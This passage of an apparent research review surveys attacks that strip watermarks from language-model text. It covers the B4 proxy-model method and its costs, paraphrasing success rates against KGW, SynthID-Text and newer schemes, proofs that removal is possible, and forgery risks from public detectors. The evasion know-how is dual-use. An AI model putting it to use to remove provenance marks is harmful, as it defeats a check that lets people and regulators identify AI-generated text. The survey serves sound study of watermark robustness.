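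Huang and colleagues tested how much data a proxy needs by training proxies for the two larger models on 100,000 to 250,000 responses watermarked with KGW or Unigram. They ran the detector on the proxies' own text. The AUC was between 96.79 and 100, and more data did not clearly raise it. B4 also removed watermarks effectively with a proxy trained on 100,000 responses. This was the smallest number tried, so a proxy may need fewer. The researchers did not report this test for AAR or EXP, where it is less certain that a proxy can learn the watermark.

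The choice of proxy model may matter more. The attackers used Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from the same family, against Qwen2-72B, and versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B against the Llama models. B4's average lead over its best rival was 19 points on Qwen, 9 on Llama-3-70B and 7 on Llama-2-7B. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger lead on Qwen to the shared tokenizer and training data. That is plausible, but the target models also differ, so attacking Qwen2-72B with a Gemma proxy would have been a better test.

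They estimated that 200,000 responses would cost about $90 at OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo prices. (Some automatically extracted copies of the paper show "$908" because the mark for footnote 8 follows the figure.) Training a proxy took 4 hours on one graphics card for the smaller model, or 9 hours on four cards for the larger. Jovanović and colleagues spent less, $42 for 30,000 longer responses, but on a grey-box attack. Not knowing the scheme therefore adds a modest dollar cost, but the attacker must pay it again for each new victim and possibly for each new key.

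### False alarms, text length and keys

The AUC averages over every possible detection threshold, including ones at which a large share of innocent writers would be accused. Two attacks with the same AUC can therefore differ greatly in how often they evade a detector with a low false-alarm rate. Suppose half the rewrites keep a strong watermark and the other half look exactly like unmarked text. The AUC is 75, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches about half of the rewrites. If every rewrite instead keeps the same faint trace, the AUC can also be 75, but the detector catches only 8 or 9% of them. The B4 results don't distinguish these cases.

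For this reason, Krishna and colleagues recommend reporting detection at a fixed low false-alarm rate. They used 1%, which they thought was probably too high for practical use. Jovanović and colleagues allowed at most 0.1%. When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, reran B4 against KGW with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, B4 removed the watermark from 71 to 89% of the texts initially detected as watermarked.

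Short texts also help the attacker. Jovanović and colleagues left out texts below 400 tokens because DIPPER alone removes most watermarks from them reasonably well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or DIPPER, KGW's AUC stayed above 85 with 200 tokens and above 90 with 600. Any watermark that remains after B4 should also be easier to detect in longer texts. For KGW on Qwen2-72B at a P-SP of 80, B4 lowered the AUC to 70. If the remaining bias per token were the same in a text of 800 tokens, the AUC would be about 86.

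Huang and colleagues did not test what happens when the provider changes keys. A proxy trained under one key would steer away from the wrong tokens once a new key applied. They also did not test the mixed keys that Gu and colleagues suggest as a defence. Mixing keys may not stop a determined attacker, since Jovanović and colleagues could still spoof a watermark when the server used several keys. But spoofing is a different task from removal, and their method is designed to look for a known kind of pattern.

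## What later tests and theory say about watermark robustness

In September 2026, Li and colleagues at Zhejiang University, who had no part in B4, published a rerun of it. They built MarkSec to compare attacks on text watermarks under one protocol, because earlier papers had used different models, texts and detection thresholds. Their main experiment produced 26,096 rewritten texts and covered six watermarking schemes, three open models, three sets of prompts and five general attacks, which rewrite a text without first studying its watermark.

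### B4 under a common protocol

MarkSec scores attacks by quality-constrained success rate (QSR), the share of all rewrites that succeed. A rewrite succeeds if the detector flagged the original but not the rewrite, and if Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text, gives the rewrite at least 3 points out of 5. Rewrites of originals that the detector missed count as failures, so a low QSR can mean that the watermark was hard to detect before the attack. On one set of prompts, a language model asked to reword the text removed the SynthID-Text watermark from 112 of the 113 texts that had a detectable one. Its QSR was only 52%, mostly because the detector had missed the other 87 originals.

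Li and colleagues separately tested five attacks, including B4, that first learn something about the watermark. They ran these only against KGW, on text from Llama-3.1-8B, with about 100 rewrites per setting. The table gives QSR in percent. DIPPER, the dedicated paraphrase model, was the best general attack in all four settings.

| KGW setting | B4 | Best other learning attack | DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
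| 1-token window, 25% green | 72 | 42 | 59 |
| 1-token window, 50% green | 60 | 41 | 63 |
| 3-token window, 25% green | 78 | 53 | 80 |
| 3-token window, 50% green | 83 | 55 | 80 |

B4 beat the four other learning attacks by 19 to 30 points, and all four did worse than DIPPER in every setting. B4's average lead over DIPPER was less than 3 points. With 100 texts per method, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 6 points, so only the 13-point gap in the first row suggests a real advantage.

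That is a much weaker result than the original one, though the two tests differ. Li and colleagues ran B4 with λ fixed at 0.5 and with a different proxy model, whereas the original result used the best of many strengths. DIPPER also ran at a single strength, and the methods had different source texts and budgets. Still, B4's success may come mostly from ordinary rewording. In the table, B4 did better against a three-token window than a one-token window, even though a proxy learns the longer window less well. DIPPER, which learns nothing about the watermark, also did better against the longer window, probably because a longer window makes KGW more fragile when text is reworded.

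MarkSec's results are more favourable to B4 on text quality, which the original experiments measured only by similarity of meaning. Prometheus gave B4's rewrites average grades of 4.2 to 4.4. The attack by Jovanović and colleagues evaded the detector about as often, but its average grades were around 3, and only 41 to 53% of its rewrites met both conditions. Among the general attacks on web text, plain rewording by a language model had the highest average QSR for all six schemes, although a different attack removed the most watermarks. All these grades are automatic, and Li and colleagues had no human readers check them.

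### Data and paraphrasers

In *RLCracker*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that B4 needs an impractical number of samples of the victim's text, up to 100,000, though they did not run B4. (B4 came from a different group, led by another Huang.) At the prices in the B4 paper, 100,000 answers would cost only about $45, but the number of requests could be an obstacle because a provider can limit or investigate accounts that send so many.

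Their measurements of plain paraphrasing are more informative. They counted a paraphrase as successful if it evaded the detector and had a P-SP score above 70. The table gives success rates in percent for texts of 1,500 tokens.

| Paraphraser | KGW | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | 88.3 |

An 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good home computer, did almost as well as GPT-4o against KGW. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised success against KGW by 31 points, more than B4 gained over DIPPER in any MarkSec setting. B4 could use a stronger paraphraser, but it isn't known how much B4's correction would then add.

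GPT-4o's success rate against Unigram fell from 49.8% on 500-token texts to 6.75% on 1,500-token texts. A newer paper, *RLCracker*, reports 98.5% success on the same 1,500-token texts, and *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (2026) reports removing watermarks much more effectively than earlier attacks did across a range of recent schemes.

*RLCracker* also proves a bound that bears on B4's objective. Let μ be the detector's average score on watermarked text and σ a measure of how widely those scores spread. If extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve, then rewrites drawn from any distribution Q have an average score of at least

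μ − √(2σ² · KL(Q‖P_w)).

By this bound, evasion requires some distance from the watermark distribution P_w, though distance does not guarantee evasion, as the rare green tokens showed. For 200-token KGW texts with an average z-score of 8.4, a threshold of 4 and σ = 1, Q must diverge from P_w by at least 4.4²/2 = 9.7, or about 0.05 per token. In the earlier worked example, B4 reached 1.52 per token. The bound therefore protects a watermark against light edits but hardly at all against a full rewrite.

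### A proof that removal is possible

*Watermarks in the Sand*, by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024), proves that no watermark can be "strong" under two assumptions. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without making the text much worse. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a text is a good response to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that a manageable number of such changes can lead from one good response to practically any other.

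In the proof, an attacker keeps changing the text and undoes any change that lowers its quality. The text takes a random walk through the good responses, and after enough steps it no longer depends on the original. Since the attacker never uses the key, the final text is also unrelated to the key, and the detector will flag it about as often as it flags unmarked text. Making the detector flag it more often would also make it flag more unmarked text. The argument applies to any watermarking scheme, and the attacker doesn't need access to the detector.

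The assumptions become more plausible as language models improve, because judging a text is usually easier than writing one. The random walk could still take many steps. MarkSec tested a practical version of it, which had an average QSR of 36% on web text, compared with 59% for DIPPER.

The attack in the theorem also preserves the quality of a response but not necessarily its meaning, which a scrubbing attack is supposed to keep. An essay on the causes of the First World War could turn into a different essay on the same question. That would suit a student who needs any decent essay, but not someone who wants to keep a particular text, which is the task B4 addresses. If the attacker rejected any change that altered the meaning, the walk would stay near the original, and a watermark hidden in the meaning might survive. This possibility probably matters little for schemes that act on single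 tokens, such as the four B4 was tested on.

### Watermarks that a proxy cannot learn

B4 depends on a proxy learning the watermark from the victim's answers. Christ, Gunn and Zamir showed in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that a scheme can prevent this. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even after many queries of its choosing. Like most of modern cryptography, their construction assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

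Like AAR, the scheme computes the random numbers for choosing tokens from a key and earlier text, but it uses a much longer stretch of text. The model first writes normally until its choices have been random enough that the same passage is very unlikely ever to occur again. The scheme then uses that whole passage and the key to compute the numbers for the tokens that follow. Because these passages practically never repeat, an attacker has no pattern to collect.

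By definition, outsiders cannot detect an undetectable watermark with any efficient algorithm. Training a proxy is an efficient algorithm, so a proxy trained on marked answers cannot differ measurably from one trained on unmarked answers. Otherwise, an outsider could use the difference to detect the watermark. B4's correction would therefore steer the rewrite away from only the victim model's style. B4 would lose the advantage it gets from learning the watermark, but its paraphraser would work as well as before.

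Paraphrasing is especially damaging to this scheme because the detector has to find the seeding passage intact, and changing one token in it changes all the numbers computed from it. Christ and Gunn later used error-correcting codes to make undetectable watermarks survive a certain share of random edits, but a paraphrase can change far more than that. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness when they tested a scheme that embeds a cryptographic signature anyone can verify. The signature took about 1,000 tokens, and replacing 30% of the eligible words with synonyms broke it.

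### SynthID-Text in use

Huang, Pu and Wan wrote that they knew of no deployment affected by B4. A month before their preprint, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, October 2024) had described a watermark in commercial use. Google had built this watermark, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbot. In a live experiment with nearly 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. Huang, Pu and Wan had not tested B4 on SynthID-Text, so their statement was defensible, but it could give the impression that text watermarks were still confined to research.

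SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1 for every round. It compares candidates in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and ties are broken at random. The detector averages these bits over the text. The average is about 0.5 for unwatermarked text and somewhat higher for watermarked text.

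Suppose "river" has a probability of 80% and "canal" 20%, and the tournament has one round and two candidates. If only "canal" has a bit of 1, it wins whenever the software draws it at least once, which happens 36% of the time. If only "river" has a 1, "canal" wins only when both candidates are "canal", which happens 4% of the time. If the two words have the same bit, the chance of "canal" stays at 20%. The four combinations of bits are equally likely, so the average chance of "canal" is still 20%. The actual scheme uses many more rounds, which strengthens the signal.

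Google has marked Gemini's text with the scheme since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic uses its own version on supported Claude models worldwide (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text*, 2026) and has been adding it to older models. It warns that the watermark may be unreliable on six of those older models if a user changes the sampling settings. Meta has TextSeal, a variant of AAR with two keys, and OpenAI introduced textGrain in October 2026. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) counts all four companies' schemes as deployed in production. All four preserve the model's probabilities on average over the possible keys. This is weaker than undetectability, because a provider that uses one key for millions of answers may still leave a pattern in them.

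Nobody appears to have published a test of B4 on SynthID-Text, but there is reason to expect B4's proxy to capture that watermark poorly. The *Nature* paper used a window of four preceding tokens. In Gu and colleagues' distillation experiments, a student model learned almost nothing of AAR with a window that long. Milis and colleagues similarly found that attacks that learned the watermark from collected text could forge it on most texts when the window was two tokens, but on at most 3% when it was three.

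An attacker may not need to learn anything about the watermark. In the *RLCracker* tests, paraphrasing worked better against SynthID-Text than against KGW with every model in the table. In MarkSec, plain rewording by a language model reached a QSR of 76 to 85% against SynthID-Text on web text. Dathathri and colleagues, who developed SynthID-Text, acknowledged in *Nature* that paraphrasing weakens it.

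*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports much lower success rates. Its best paraphraser, an older model called Pegasus, succeeded on 14% of SynthID-Text outputs and 23% of Unigram outputs. But for Unigram, the paper counted a success only when the z-score fell below 0. That is stricter than any practical detector, and many unmarked texts would fail it. After paraphrasing, the average z-score was 0.93 and the highest was 3.54, so all the paraphrased texts would have passed as unmarked at the usual threshold of 4.

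### How the 2026 schemes fare

Newer schemes remain vulnerable to paraphrasing. Luan and colleagues designed VOW, a scheme related to KGW, to let an organisation check its own documents for a watermark without showing them to the provider. Its detector finds 99.4% of watermarked 200-token texts at a false-alarm rate set to 1 in 100,000. After GPT-3.5 Turbo or the newer GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrases the texts, the detector finds fewer than 10%, even with the permitted false-alarm rate raised to 1%. Luan and colleagues report that none of the schemes they tested stays reliably detectable after paraphrasing, and they recommend VOW only for text that is still fairly intact.

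te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the watermark into the model's weights, so that it survives if someone steals the model. Paraphrasing by a 7-billion-parameter model cut detection from 95.3% to 34.9% for one watermarked model and from 91.6% to 57.0% for another, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. They acknowledge that, of the attacks that leave the model itself alone, paraphrasing hurts detection the most. Their results are better than VOW's, but the paraphrasers and texts were different, so this doesn't show that the scheme is more robust.

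Milis and colleagues at Meta had a 3-billion-parameter model reword watermarked answers of about 360 tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, this removed the watermark from 82% of texts marked with the two-key method behind TextSeal, 70% of those marked with a one-key version similar to AAR, and 90% of those marked with KGW. When the attacker also had a detector that answered only yes or no, removal for the two-key method rose to 93%, with slightly less change to the text. A detector therefore helps, but an attacker without one, as B4 assumes, can still remove most watermarks. Given this weakness, Milis and colleagues argue that providers could publish a detector for one of two keys and keep the other private. A detector that reveals a score for each token would be much riskier because it also makes forgery easy. In their tests, up to 79% of forgeries succeeded.

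### The legal duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Now Leaves Machine-Readable Marks on AI-Generated Content* that the transparency requirements took effect on August 2, 2026. Article 50(2) doesn't set a minimum detection rate or specify which attacks a watermark must survive. A provider could therefore argue that a watermark is lawful even if most paraphrases remove it, since no known scheme is reliably more robust. That argument would weaken if a more robust scheme became practical, because the duty depends on the state of the art.
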